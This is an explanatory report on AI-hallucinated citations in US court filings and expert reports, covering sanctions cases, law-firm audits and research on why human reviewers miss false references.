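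She also cited a standing order (a judge's general rules for cases in their court) from Judge Eumi Lee, who was presiding over the lawsuit. The order requires a certification that the lead trial lawyer "has personally verified the content's accuracy". Van Keulen found that the team had provided neither the certification nor the verification. Under this requirement, a senior lawyer would have had to check the footnote, but would have caught the error only by comparing the names. Everyone Dukanovic described had tried to verify the content's accuracy, but took that to mean the accuracy of the claim.

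Judge Van Keulen settled the sampling dispute separately. At the hearing, Chen testified that a margin of 10% to 50% was acceptable, and the publishers' expert accepted 5% to 25%. The judge took the overlap, 10% to 25%, chose a margin of about 11.3%, and ordered Anthropic to produce 5 million records. The article that Latham had added to support 25% gave the same range as Chen's testimony, so it was equally consistent with the much larger sample that Anthropic had to produce.

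Latham said it had introduced "multiple levels of additional review", but Dukanovic didn't say what the additional reviewers would compare. If they also click the link and check whether the article supports the claim, they are likely to miss the same kind of error.

In 2026 another firm, Boies Schiller, reported that a citation check had failed. *Anatomy Of A Citation Hallucination* (Riley, 2026) describes a consumer lawsuit against Amazon in Seattle in which the plaintiffs' lawyers said that a generative AI tool had introduced a false citation while they were using it to "harmonize" drafts of a brief. A fifth-year associate at the firm, assigned to check the citations, missed it. In neither case had the lawyers asked the AI to find authorities. A firm policy that covers only legal research with AI, as much of Butler Snow's did, could easily miss this kind of use, because tidying a footnote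 or smoothing a draft doesn't feel like research.

### LeDoux v. Outliers: the same errors in two experts' reports

In *Concord*, the lawyers mislabeled a real article. A lawyer in Tacoma, Washington, contributed to expert reports whose references were much worse. Her client, JoAnn LeDoux, was an Army nurse whose positive amphetamine test led to her court-martial. LeDoux blamed the result on cognitive supplements from a company called Outliers, and she sued Outliers and others involved in making and selling them.

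The defendants' lawyers checked citations in at least five of her filings against the sources and gave the judge tables of the errors in each document. Kim (2026), a lawyer at Dechert who writes for companies' defence lawyers, credits this method. The false material included more than a dozen quotations attributed to expert reports and transcripts, including one attributed to the deposition of James Kababick, one of LeDoux's own experts. Judge Tiffany Cartwright looked for every quotation in the defendants' table and found none in the documents cited.

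On February 4, 2026, in the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order to Show Cause* (2026), Cartwright turned to the expert reports. Kababick's cited several articles that did not exist or that other people had written. The defendants had listed ten such citations, and she thought all ten appeared similarly incorrect. She gave one example in detail:

| Element | Kababick's report | The article |
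|---|---|---|
| Authors | Bynum ND and others | Kranenburg and others, with no Bynum among them |
| Title | Begins "Distinguishing drug isomers in the forensic laboratory" and ends "library matching" | The same except for the ending, "the use of library match scores as a new source of information" |
| Journal | *Forensic Chemistry* | *Forensic Science International* |
| Year | 2022 | 2019 |

The title in this citation is mostly right, unlike the one in Chen's footnote, but nearly every detail that Chen's footnote had right is wrong here. A web search for the title would probably have found the real article and seemed to confirm the citation. A search of the named journal's 2022 issues would not have found it.

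A second expert, Ronald Shippee, cited the same articles with the same errors. Two specialists working independently could easily cite the same articles, but they would not credit one to the same wrong author. Cartwright wrote that this suggested LeDoux's lawyer might have been involved enough in drafting the reports to "jeopardize the experts' independence". One expert could also have copied the other's references, which may be why she put it cautiously.

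On February 11 the lawyer "vehemently" denied using AI, according to Law360's *LeDoux v. Outliers Inc et al* (2026). By the time the court sanctioned her on July 24, she was blaming her unfamiliarity with two well-known consumer AI tools and conceded that she had not independently verified the citations. NWSidebar's *Federal Court* (2026), a post on the Washington State Bar Association's blog, reports that the court called her "blind trust" in the programs unfounded. The court fined her $3,000 and ordered her to certify in every later filing in the case that she had checked all the citations.

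### What Kababick and Shippee checked

The lawyer also conceded that she helped prepare the expert reports and that the two AI tools had generated the false citations in them. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI 'Hallucinated' Citations* adds, citing the July order, that the experts "apparently did not verify" the citations. This is the most direct evidence of what Kababick and Shippee did, but it is second-hand. Neither expert has a published sworn account like Hancock's or Dukanovic's, and the lawyer had reason to spread the blame.

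The errors support the blog's wording. The report gave the wrong authors, journal and year for the article in Cartwright's example, which would have made it hard for an expert to find and read. An expert who tried to find all ten articles from the list would very likely have noticed that something was wrong, so most likely neither man used the list to look anything up. They may still have known some of the real articles from earlier work, as Hancock did, and believed the points those articles were cited for. The public accounts don't say whether either expert saw the references before signing, or what the lawyer told them about where the references came from.

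An expert who signs a declaration appears to vouch for its references, even when lawyers compiled them. According to Dukanovic, Chen read the sources, which protected the substance of her opinion but left the footnote wrong. Kababick and Shippee seem to have done less.

On August 18, 2026, the court excluded an expert whose report LeDoux's lawyer had submitted to keep the defendants from winning without a trial. It held that the hallucinated citations made his opinions unreliable under Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony, and that they "shatter" his credibility. The *Kohls* judge had used the same word about Hancock. NWSidebar doesn't name the expert. He may not have been Kababick or Shippee, because in January the court had excluded other experts on procedural grounds and noted hallucinated citations in at least one of their reports.

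Without his report, LeDoux did not have enough evidence to proceed, and the court entered judgment for the defendants. Mealey's *Judge Excludes Expert After AI Errors, Grants Summary Judgment* (2026) confirms that the court dismissed the case with prejudice, so she can't bring the same claims again. Her lawyer was fined $3,000.

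## What firms' own investigations and the case counts show

The sworn accounts from Butler Snow, Latham and others explain how particular false citations got through, but not how often this happens. Some firms later checked other filings by the same lawyers, which comes closer to measuring the frequency. The most thorough of these searches found no more false citations.

### The Morgan Lewis audit

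By the hearing on May 21, 2025, Butler Snow had checked the other filings in *Johnson v. Dunn* and nine from three other cases. William Lunsford had also spent about four hours going through emails and drafts that Matthew Reeves had circulated. Neither search found another false citation. Judge Manasco of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama wrote in her order that Lunsford's testimony that day seemed to have deepened the firm's concern. The firm then widened its search to every filing since April 1, 2023, in Alabama's federal courts and the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court above them, in any case where one of five lawyers had appeared. The five were the three she later punished, plus Daniel Chism and Lynette Potter.

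That produced 52 dockets (court case files), of which 40 contained legal citations to review. Butler Snow's lawyers examined every citation in the 40. The firm then paid Morgan Lewis, another large firm, to repeat the work. Law360's *Butler Snow Calls Bogus AI Citations An 'Isolated Event'* reports that Morgan Lewis used its own protocols. Twenty-eight of its lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings. They found no fabricated citations and no real source that "did not bear on the proposition" it was cited for. The second finding does not establish that every source supported the proposition, since a case can bear on a point without supporting it.

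The fabrication rate can be above zero even when a check finds no fabricated citations. Suppose each citation has the same probability p of being fabricated, independently of the others. The chance that n citations include no fabrications is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For large n, it is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is close to −3. With 2,400 citations, the bound is about 3 in 2,400, or one in 800.

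But the citations in a filing are not independent. Four of Reeves's five were in one paragraph. The event to count is a lawyer pasting in chatbot research without checking it, which tends to produce several bad citations or none. Counting filings instead of citations gives a bound of 3 in 330, or about one in 110. Even that may be too low, because a lawyer who does this once may do it again in later filings, as Reeves did within a few days. If the 40 dockets are the independent units, the bound rises to about one in 14.

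These are upper bounds, and the true rate could be much lower. But the audit leaves out the two motions that prompted it. If they were not among the 330 filings, adding them gives two bad filings in 332, or one in 166. Counting them may make the lawyers look worse than they are, since nobody would have run the audit without them, but leaving them out favors the lawyers. Reeves said he started using ChatGPT in about March 2024, eleven months after the audit's starting date, so the filings from those months are little evidence of what happened once he had it. Manasco's order doesn't break the filings down by date.

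The audit also can't show whether anyone's checking worked. It would have found no fabrications whether the lawyers had looked up every citation or had looked up none but never used a chatbot for research. William Cranford and Lunsford described something closer to the second case, at least for citations that a supervisor added.

Finding no fake citations does make heavy unchecked use of ChatGPT unlikely. If the five lawyers had pasted in 50 unchecked citations at the 6.57% error rate that Liu and colleagues found for GPT-5.1, and the errors were independent, there would have been only about a 3% chance that all 50 were real. At the 1.23% rate of the best GPT-4o version, the chance is about 54%, so light use of a good model could easily have produced no fake citations. Reeves's results suggest that narrow requests for cases on a particular point may produce errors much more often than these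 rates.

Butler Snow told the court that the *Johnson* motions were "an isolated event". The audit supports this only for the filings it covered, which were one team's work in one state's federal courts and the appeals court above them. Manasco used the audit for a narrower purpose, to decide whether to suspend the three lawyers from practice in her district. The two reviews reassured her that suspension was not needed to protect other courts and cases.

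### Goldberg Segalla: an investigation that found one case

Goldberg Segalla, a firm of about 440 lawyers, also told a court that it had investigated errors in a motion, and its opponents then found many more. The firm was defending the Chicago Housing Authority. In January 2025, a jury had ordered the authority to pay about $24 million over brain damage to two children from lead paint. In a motion on March 17, the firm challenged the verdict, partly because the trial judge had excluded evidence of other sources of lead. It cited *Mack v. Anderson*, in which the Illinois Supreme Court had supposedly allowed such evidence. On May 20, the children's lawyers told the court that *Mack* seemed to have been "invented out of thin-air".

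In *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority* (Circuit Court of Cook County, 2025), Judge Thomas Cushing wrote that Danielle Malaty, a partner who had been a lawyer for eleven years, drafted parts of the motion with ChatGPT and did not check the cases. She knew that the program could "hallucinate" but said she did not realize it could invent a case complete with a name and publication details. She expected three other partners to review her work: Daniel Woods; William O'Connell, who co-led the firm's appellate group; and Larry Mason, the lead trial lawyer, who signed the motion. The Chicago Tribune, quoted in Above the Law's *Partner Who Wrote About AI Ethics, Fired For Citing Fake AI Cases*, also lists the Housing Authority's in-house counsel among the reviewers.

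Mason told Cushing that he had read the motion for typing errors and factual accuracy, and that nobody expected him to "cite check over 58 cases". He relied on the people who had worked on the motion before him, and on O'Connell's expertise for the law. He had also avoided the section on other sources of lead because he "kept losing that one" at trial, and planned to read its cases when he prepared for oral argument. Malaty had relied on the later reviewers.

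The *Mack* citation contained an inconsistency that was visible without a database. The motion attributed the ruling to the state supreme court but cited "Ill. App. 3d", the series that publishes decisions of the Appellate Court, one level down. Lawyers make this mistake with real cases too, so it didn't prove the case was fake, but it gave a careful reader a reason to look the case up. The reviewers either didn't notice it or let it pass.

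From July 2023 until March 12, 2025, Goldberg Segalla prohibited the use of AI without approval from its IT department and leadership. From March 12, five days before the motion was filed, it instead required lawyers to review AI output "meticulously". Mason told Cushing in July that he had no reason to suspect an invented case because the firm prohibited lawyers from using AI. Malaty had started using ChatGPT on the case on January 6, so some of her use broke the ban. If Mason believed the ban was still in force, that belief made him less careful.

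In June the firm told the court that an "exhaustive investigation" had traced the problem to one attorney who had failed to verify one citation. At a hearing on July 17 Mason insisted three times that only one case was involved. The children's lawyers then read the filings more closely, but Above the Law (2025) reports that they got through only part of the docket in the five days before they filed a motion for sanctions. They found that the post-trial motion cited cases fourteen times for something the cases did not hold. An earlier filing from January had seven wrong citations or false quotations. A February request for more time had five more, along with a second nonexistent case, *First Chicago Bank v. Brandwein*.

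Most of these were real cases with invented holdings. The motion cited *Barry v. Owens-Corning Fiberglass* as reducing an excessive award, but the Illinois Supreme Court had refused to reduce it. It cited *Johnson v. Mers* for a reduction in damages for pain and suffering, but that case never went to trial. Looking up the case names would have found nothing wrong. If the investigators checked only whether the cases existed, that would explain how they could report only one false citation, but Cushing's order does not describe what they did. Cushing observed that Mason had 58 days to read the cases after learning about *Mack*, or about one a day.

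The firm later corrected all three filings, but it attributed only two errors to AI, the citations to the nonexistent cases *Mack* and *Brandwein*, and gave no cause for the rest. The other errors look like a chatbot's work, and Malaty admitted using ChatGPT on all three filings without checking the cases it produced. But the order does not establish who wrote each false passage, and lawyers misdescribed cases long before ChatGPT.

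Cushing ordered Mason to pay $10,000 and the firm $49,500 to the children's lawyers, and struck two sections of the motion. Goldberg Segalla had already fired Malaty.

### Gordon Rees: 2,700 documents and one lawyer

Gordon Rees has more than 1,600 lawyers in over 80 offices, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *One of the 100 Biggest American Law Firms Pays >$50K* (2025). One of them, Cassie Preston in Atlanta, represented a company that supplied heart-surgery services to an Alabama hospital. The hospital had gone bankrupt, and the company wanted to be paid from the hospital's Medicare money. Preston had little bankruptcy experience and did not consult the firm's bankruptcy group.

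In *In re Jackson Hospital & Clinic, Inc.* (2025), Judge Christopher Hawkins of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Middle District of Alabama described questioning a lawyer's authorities at two hearings in July. At one, she insisted that *Columbia Gas*, a decision about a natural gas company, was specific to Medicare. When she asked him on July 29 to reconsider his rulings against her client, he checked the citations himself, as did the hospital and a lender financing it through the bankruptcy. They found cases that did not exist, quotations that were not in the cases, and cases that did not support the argument.

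Preston called these clerical defects. Less than ninety minutes before the hearing on August 26, she filed more papers with new errors, including one of the invented quotations, now attributed to a different case. Hawkins asked her whether anyone had used generative AI to prepare the July motion. She said no and added that a younger attorney had started the motion. She later admitted that this was misleading and that she had known someone other than an associate at the firm had used AI.

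The opposing lawyers' complaint went to Preston, who had caused the problem, and Gordon Rees' management heard about the problem only after Hawkins issued a show-cause order a week later, on August 28. Hawkins had urged Preston to talk to the firm's leaders during a break in the hearing, but Gordon Rees' *Response to Order to Show Cause* (2025) confirms that she didn't. Goldberg Segalla had at least three reviewers besides Malaty, but the court papers don't show that anyone at Gordon Rees reviewed Preston's motion after her.

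Gordon Rees had required lawyers to verify AI output since June 2023. It updated that policy on July 30, 2025, the day after Preston's motion, without knowing about her case. It had no record that she had acknowledged either version. In September it adopted a broader rule that every lawyer must check an entire court filing, including whether the citations "reflect what the cases actually say", or confirm that another lawyer on the case has done so. Requiring confirmation addresses the failure in *Lacey*, where nobody asked whether the citations had been checked, but it can't help when only one lawyer is on the case. The firm also assigned a partner to work with Preston on every case she had been handling alone.

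For its investigation, the firm's IT department listed about 2,700 documents that Preston had prepared since joining. A partner picked out the court filings with legal citations and checked them on Westlaw. Hawkins wrote that this revealed a Georgia case in which someone had alerted the court to an AI hallucination in one of Preston's filings. But according to the firm's response, someone had already told management about the Georgia filing on September 11, and the investigation found nothing else.

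This might mean that Preston had rarely relied on AI. The 2,700 figure covers every document she prepared, so it is not comparable to Morgan Lewis's 330. Neither the order nor the response gives the number of filings or citations the partner checked, so it isn't possible to calculate an upper bound on the error rate.

Gordon Rees paid the hospital's and the lender's legal fees, which totaled $55,721.20. Hawkins imposed no further penalty on the firm but, as ABA Journal reports, ordered it to give its lawyers his opinion and the new policies and to verify that they had received them.

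### Sullivan & Cromwell: a review that missed the errors

In April 2026 the same thing happened to Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious firms in the United States. The firm represented the court-appointed liquidators of Prince Global Holdings in a New York bankruptcy court. On April 9 it filed an emergency motion that, according to Legal Cheek (2026), misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist. Opposing counsel, Boies Schiller, reported the errors to the court.

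Andrew Dietderich, co-head of Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring group, apologized to Chief Judge Martin Glenn in a letter filed in *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026). He had learned of the problem on the evening of April 16, two days before the letter. The letter acknowledged AI hallucinations and came with a schedule correcting each error. It also cited the firm's "comprehensive policies and training requirements", as quoted in Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*.

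Reports of the letter describe the failed review in two ways. Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the firm did not follow its protocols or properly review the citations. Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors* reports that the firm's standard review process failed to detect the errors. Someone may have skipped the check, someone may have done it and missed a nonexistent case, or both. A rule requiring a cite-check would help only if someone had skipped the check.

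The firm re-reviewed everything it had filed in the case and, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026), found no other errors that it believed to be AI-related. This does not rule out other errors. Like Goldberg Segalla, the firm had to judge which errors came from AI, and either a chatbot or a careless person can misquote a statute.

All four firms had rules on AI before their false citations came to light. Like Butler Snow's, the rules that the court papers describe were addressed mainly to the person using the tool.

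### Who finds the errors

None of these firms discovered its false citations before an opponent or a judge did. The same is true of the other filings where the record shows who noticed first.

| Who noticed first | Case |
|---|---|
| Opposing lawyers | *Mata*, *Johnson*, *Wadsworth*, *Iovino*, *Kohls*, *Concord*, *LeDoux*, *Jordan*, Prince Global |
| Opposing lawyers and the judge, separately | Jackson Hospital |
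| The judge, special master or court staff | *Lacey*, the Melbourne murder trial |
| A lawyer who joined the same side later | *Cohen* |

Opposing lawyers caught the errors in ten of the thirteen cases, including the one where the judge also checked. These are well-documented cases, mostly involving large firms or recognized experts, so the proportion can't be applied to court filings in general. The table lists no firm as having caught its own error, partly because a citation deleted before filing leaves no record.

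Opposing lawyers have a motive to check citations, but they may not be paid for the time it takes. The lawyer for the Chicago children spent 59.5 hours uncovering the errors, in a case where he would be paid only from the winnings. "But for his work, none of this would have come to light," Cushing wrote. The January filing with seven errors had been on the docket for six months, and the February filing with *Brandwein* for five, before he became suspicious enough to check them closely. *Mack* was easier to find because it concerned the central dispute about evidence in a motion that threatened a $24 million verdict.

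Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps the best-known public list of cases, an online database of court decisions that deal with hallucinated material in filings. The list can miss an error that someone has noticed if no court writes about it. After Preston's Georgia filing, for example, another Gordon Rees lawyer took over the case and settled the issues about AI, which may have left a judge with nothing to write about. The list also wouldn't show how much was wrong in each case. *Jordan*, for example, is a single decision that covers errors in three filings.

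Comparing types of filer is harder still. In 2025 a South Carolina bankruptcy court found that Paul Held, a solo lawyer with 40 years' experience, had cited fake cases from Microsoft Copilot. Bloomberg Law reports that he blamed haste and a naive understanding of the technology. Counting cases like his against those involving large firms such as Goldberg Segalla would not show which group is more careless without knowing how many filings each group makes and what share use AI.

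It would also require knowing how closely opponents and judges read each group's filings. Large firms often face opponents who can afford to look up every case, so their false citations are more likely to come to light. People who represent themselves often face a lawyer with a legal database, which has the same effect. Errors are probably hardest to detect in small disputes where neither side can afford to check the other's citations and the judge is busy. A total compiled from decisions would be a minimum, and each group's share would partly reflect whether its opponents were willing to check.

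## Experiments and field studies on whether experts notice false references

Audits and case counts can't show how often review catches a false citation. Researchers could measure this by planting false citations in a draft and counting how many experienced reviewers catch, but no published experiment appears to have done so with senior lawyers or expert witnesses. The closest evidence comes from law students using AI, doctors given wrong advice by software, nurses checking each other's work, and scholars who reviewed papers containing invented references.

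### Law students and judges using AI

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, ran a randomized trial with upper-level law students at Minnesota and Michigan. The students did six assignments typical of a first- or second-year associate's work, such as a legal memo and a motion to consolidate cases. Each student did two without AI, two with Vincent AI and two with o1-preview. Vincent AI is a legal tool that retrieves real sources before it writes. OpenAI's o1-preview works through a problem before answering, but it had no legal database to draw on.

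Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* reports that students' finished work contained 11 hallucinations with o1-preview, 3 with Vincent and 4 without AI. The 127 students produced about 254 pieces of work in each condition, so even with o1-preview there were only about four hallucinations per hundred assignments. If o1-preview made no difference and the errors were independent, 15 hallucinations would still split between o1-preview and no AI at least as unevenly as 11 to 4 about 12% of the time. Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* gives 137 participants for the published version, but ten more students would barely change these figures.

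The trial doesn't show how well the students caught inventions, because the graders saw only what was left after the students finished. The eleven hallucinations that remained might be a tenth of what o1-preview invented, or nearly all of it. The total seems to include made-up facts as well as made-up authorities, though Johnston's *Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG)* quotes the researchers as saying that some of the model's cases were "entirely fabricated". The summaries don't describe the four hallucinations in the unaided work.

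The trial also found that work done with AI was "largely free of typos, comma splices, and other distracting errors", according to a passage quoted in *Ready for Primetime* (2025), a press release from vLex, which then owned Vincent. William Cranford at Butler Snow and Peter LoDuca in *Mata* both read mainly for grammar and flow. Sloppy prose sometimes makes a reader look harder at the content, and AI removes that cue without making the citations more reliable.

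An earlier trial of GPT-4, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz's *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), found large gains in speed and only slight, inconsistent gains in quality. A third trial, published in April 2026 by four Minnesota professors, gave about 100 students a packet of five sources, so they did not need to find authorities and had little occasion to cite invented ones. At the end, the students had twenty minutes to revise a memo with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* reports that in many cases the revision made the memo slightly worse. AI tended to improve the weakest students' work and could make the strongest students' work worse. If ability protected people from bad suggestions, the strongest students should have lost least, but the subject was new to all of them, so the trial is weak evidence about specialists.

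A smaller Australian study is more directly relevant. Armin Alimardani, who teaches law at the University of Wollongong, trained his students to verify AI output and then let them use it for an assignment on autonomous vehicles. Of 72 students, 28 agreed to let him study their work. In LSJ's *The siren's song of GenAI*, he writes that wholly fabricated sources were rare and that students more often cited real sources for claims those sources did not support. One student wrote that autonomous vehicles could remove nine out of ten cars in urban areas, but the source's figure applied only to shared "TaxiBots" combined with high-capacity public transport in a mid-sized European city.

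Alimardani's account of his own marking may matter more than the students' errors. Although he was marking work in his own specialty, he initially missed several plausible inaccuracies. He found them only when he spent several hours on each assignment comparing every claim with its source, and he thinks he would probably have missed many of them without the study. This is one man's recollection rather than a measured detection rate, but direct reports of experts missing AI errors and later finding them are rare.

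He attributes the students' lapses to "verification drift", in which users start out cautious and gradually come to trust polished output. This is plausible and fits the case of Matthew Reeves, who knew the risks of ChatGPT and had used it at work for a year. But the study did not track the students' caution over time, and some may have run out of time or never meant to check.

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to receive or not receive an AI assistant that searches the country's case law. The assistant plus training in its use corresponded to a 6.3% rise in cases resolved, with no rise in appeals. The training also steered judges away from open-ended legal questions, where answers are harder to verify. But the paper does not report hallucination rates, as Telkom University's *Pakistani judges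 give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) points out. The appeal rate is a poor substitute for them, because a fabricated case could get into a judgment without anyone appealing.

The other project, a test by the company Vals AI, compared lawyers with AI tools on legal research questions. The lawyers were 69% accurate and the tools 78% to 81%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). The test measured how well lawyers answer questions, which is a different skill from spotting a false answer in someone else's draft.

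### Doctors and wrong advice from software

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Medical researchers have studied it in trained professionals by giving them advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest comparison of professionals with different levels of experience, a study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

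| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the advice was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong, either by following the advice or for some other reason. When the advice was good, the groups performed almost equally, so a hospital that looked only at ordinary cases could not have told which of its doctors were really checking.

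Other medical studies also find that training helps. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast-imaging decisions, reports an odds ratio of 0.09 for seniority, which would make the odds of error roughly one-eleventh as high. However, the study had only 20 clusters of residents and used written case descriptions, and the researchers call for larger studies. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that juniors and non-specialists also agree more often with incorrect AI output.

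Training people about AI itself seems to help less. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. All the doctors could consult GPT-4o's recommendations on six cases, but for half of them the researchers had put errors into three of the recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the rest. The trial was small, but firms' AI policies assume users like these doctors, who are trained and know that the tool makes mistakes.

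It is unclear how far the protective effect of experience extends to citations. A radiologist can examine the mammogram and form an opinion that contradicts the software, but a lawyer reading "Kelley v. City of Birmingham, 2021 WL 1118031" has nothing to compare it with until they open a database. Knowing the field helps only if an unfamiliar case name is itself suspicious, and in American law it rarely is, because trial courts issue far more decisions than any specialist can remember. However, a lawyer can find out within a few minutes whether a case exists, whereas a radiologist cannot look up the right answer to a mammogram. According to the same medical review, people defer more to AI when its output is harder to corroborate. If so, lawyers would be expected to defer very little on whether a case exists and much more on whether it supports the point.

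Automation bias also can't explain what most of the reviewers did. Steven Schwartz, Reeves and Rudwin Ayala knew they were using a chatbot, but Cranford, Keian Vahedy and the others who handled the citations later didn't know one had been used, so they were trusting a colleague. If that trust was the problem, teaching them about chatbots would do little good.

Warnings have mixed effects even on people who know they are using AI. In a Boston University study described in Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, researchers told students that ChatGPT summarizes academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex math. The students became significantly more likely to verify its summaries, but not its math. Some said they already trusted AI at math, and some blamed the time limit. In a Wharton School experiment, feedback on each item and cash for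 correct answers reduced but did not eliminate deference to faulty AI. Neither study tested lawyers, and the Wharton result is a little discouraging because most lawyers get no feedback on a false citation until a judge has found it.

### Errors that almost never occur

People miss things more often when those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to find a tool among overlapping pictures of objects, a task a little like screening luggage. When half of the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% of the images did, they missed 30%. They stopped searching sooner because they had learned that a tool was rarely there.

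Experts also miss more targets when the targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of a breast screening program over nine months. Cancer is rare in screening, so the extra cases hardly changed how often the radiologists saw it. They missed 30% of these cancers, compared with 12% when radiologists read the same set in a single session, where half of the images showed cancer.

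Fabricated citations have been far rarer than that in most lawyers' experience. Suppose the true rate were one in 800, the upper bound from the Morgan Lewis audit assuming the citations were independent. A checker who spent three minutes on each lookup would work for 40 hours for each fabricated citation found. The work is still worthwhile because it also turns up overruled cases and wrong page numbers, but it gives a checker almost no practice at recognizing an invented case.

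The mammogram results apply better to garbled citations than to citations of cases that do not exist. A database search for a nonexistent case returns nothing, which is much harder to overlook than a faint shadow on an image. For these citations, the rarity of such errors probably affects whether checkers bother to search and how they explain an empty result. Schwartz had an empty result and decided that the case must be hard to find. When a citation is garbled, the error is on the page and the checker has to see it, as with a mammogram. The Latham cite-checkers who fixed the page numbers in Chen's footnote and missed the false title fit this pattern, though nobody has run such an experiment on footnotes.

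### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals have for decades required two nurses to check the drug, the dose and the patient before giving a medicine, particularly when the drug is dangerous or the patient is a child. Researchers distinguish an independent check, in which the second nurse works out the answer without knowing the first nurse's, from a primed check, in which the first nurse says something like "this is five milligrams, all right?" and the second confirms it.

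Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in an Australian children's hospital. Hospital rules required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses, and nurses almost always did one. But only 36 of these doses (about 1%) had an independent check, while 3,296 had a primed check and 231 had an incomplete check or none. The error rate was not significantly lower with a double-check than without one (odds ratio 0.89, 95% interval 0.65 to 1.21). Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes.

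In the study, primed checks did little good, and there were too few independent checks to show much about them. There is some evidence that a second nurse can help, since errors were less likely when nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it (odds ratio 0.71). They may have picked the doses they were unsure about, in which case they were looking for an error rather than completing a procedure, which would be closer to what opposing lawyers do.

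A randomized trial gave more support to second checks. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors* (Douglass et al., 2018) tested 43 pairs of nurses in a simulated ward with planted mistakes. Of the nurses who checked alone, 91% missed a dosage error, compared with 67% of those who double-checked. Everyone who double-checked noticed a wrong vial, compared with 54% of those working alone. With so few pairs, the difference for the dosage error could still be due to chance. The nurses also encountered two errors in one session, so they were not working under the conditions that made the radiologists miss cancers. But the trial makes it hard to argue that second checks are useless in principle.

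Reviewers tend to confirm what they already believe, and most of those in the court cases expected the citations to be sound. Lunsford scanned a draft in fifteen minutes, knowing that Reeves had already revised it. Vahedy assumed the cases in Copeland's outline had already been checked, and the *Concord* cite-checkers knew which article the footnote meant.

A second checker can also make the first one work less hard. If one checker catches an error 70% of the time, two who work separately, and as hard as they would alone, should miss only 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and their individual rates fall to about 45%, together they catch 1 − 0.55², or 70%. The firm is then paying two people to catch what one would catch alone. If their rates fall further, one checker who knows no one else is checking would catch more. These figures assume that the two miss errors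 independently. If both read the facts and skip the citations, the second checker catches no additional false citations, however hard they work.

People check less carefully when a partner or a machine shares the job. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) found that people monitoring an automated system checked it less often when a partner had the same task than when they worked alone. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch asked 42 people to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the other half saw boards that a robot had apparently already inspected, with the defects it had found marked. On average, people working alone found 4.2 of the five defects the robot had missed, and people working after the robot found 3.3, although both groups spent about as long on the pictures and looked over about as much of each board. The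 second group seems to have looked at defects without taking them in.

The participants were not professionals, and their partner in the second study was a robot. Still, the result casts doubt on the common remedy of recording that a second person has reviewed the document. Time spent and pages opened would have looked the same in both groups. At Goldberg Segalla, the drafter relied on later reviewers and the signer relied on earlier ones.

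### Invented references that passed peer review

Scholarly journals and conferences send papers to other specialists before publishing them. These reviewers have no loyalty to the writers and are supposed to look for weaknesses, so they are better placed to catch false references than a colleague at the writer's own firm. If knowing the subject were enough to expose false references, few should get past them.

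*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares the two largest counts of fabricated references in research papers. Topaz and colleagues, writing in the *Lancet*, examined about 2.5 million biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. One paper in 2,828 had such a reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in early 2026, a tenfold rise in about three years. Zhao and colleagues estimated that about 147,000 fabricated references appeared in 2025 across four large collections of papers. The two figures can't be averaged because Topaz's is a tally of identified references, Zhao's is an estimate, and the collections differ. Both studies found a steep rise as chatbots spread.

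Conferences in fields close to AI have a higher share. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) checked every paper from three leading computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 had at least one hallucinated reference, and half of these came from the most recent conference. More than 100 of the affected papers at that conference had been accepted to its main program or companion volume. The reviewers there study language models professionally, but their expertise did not keep the references out.

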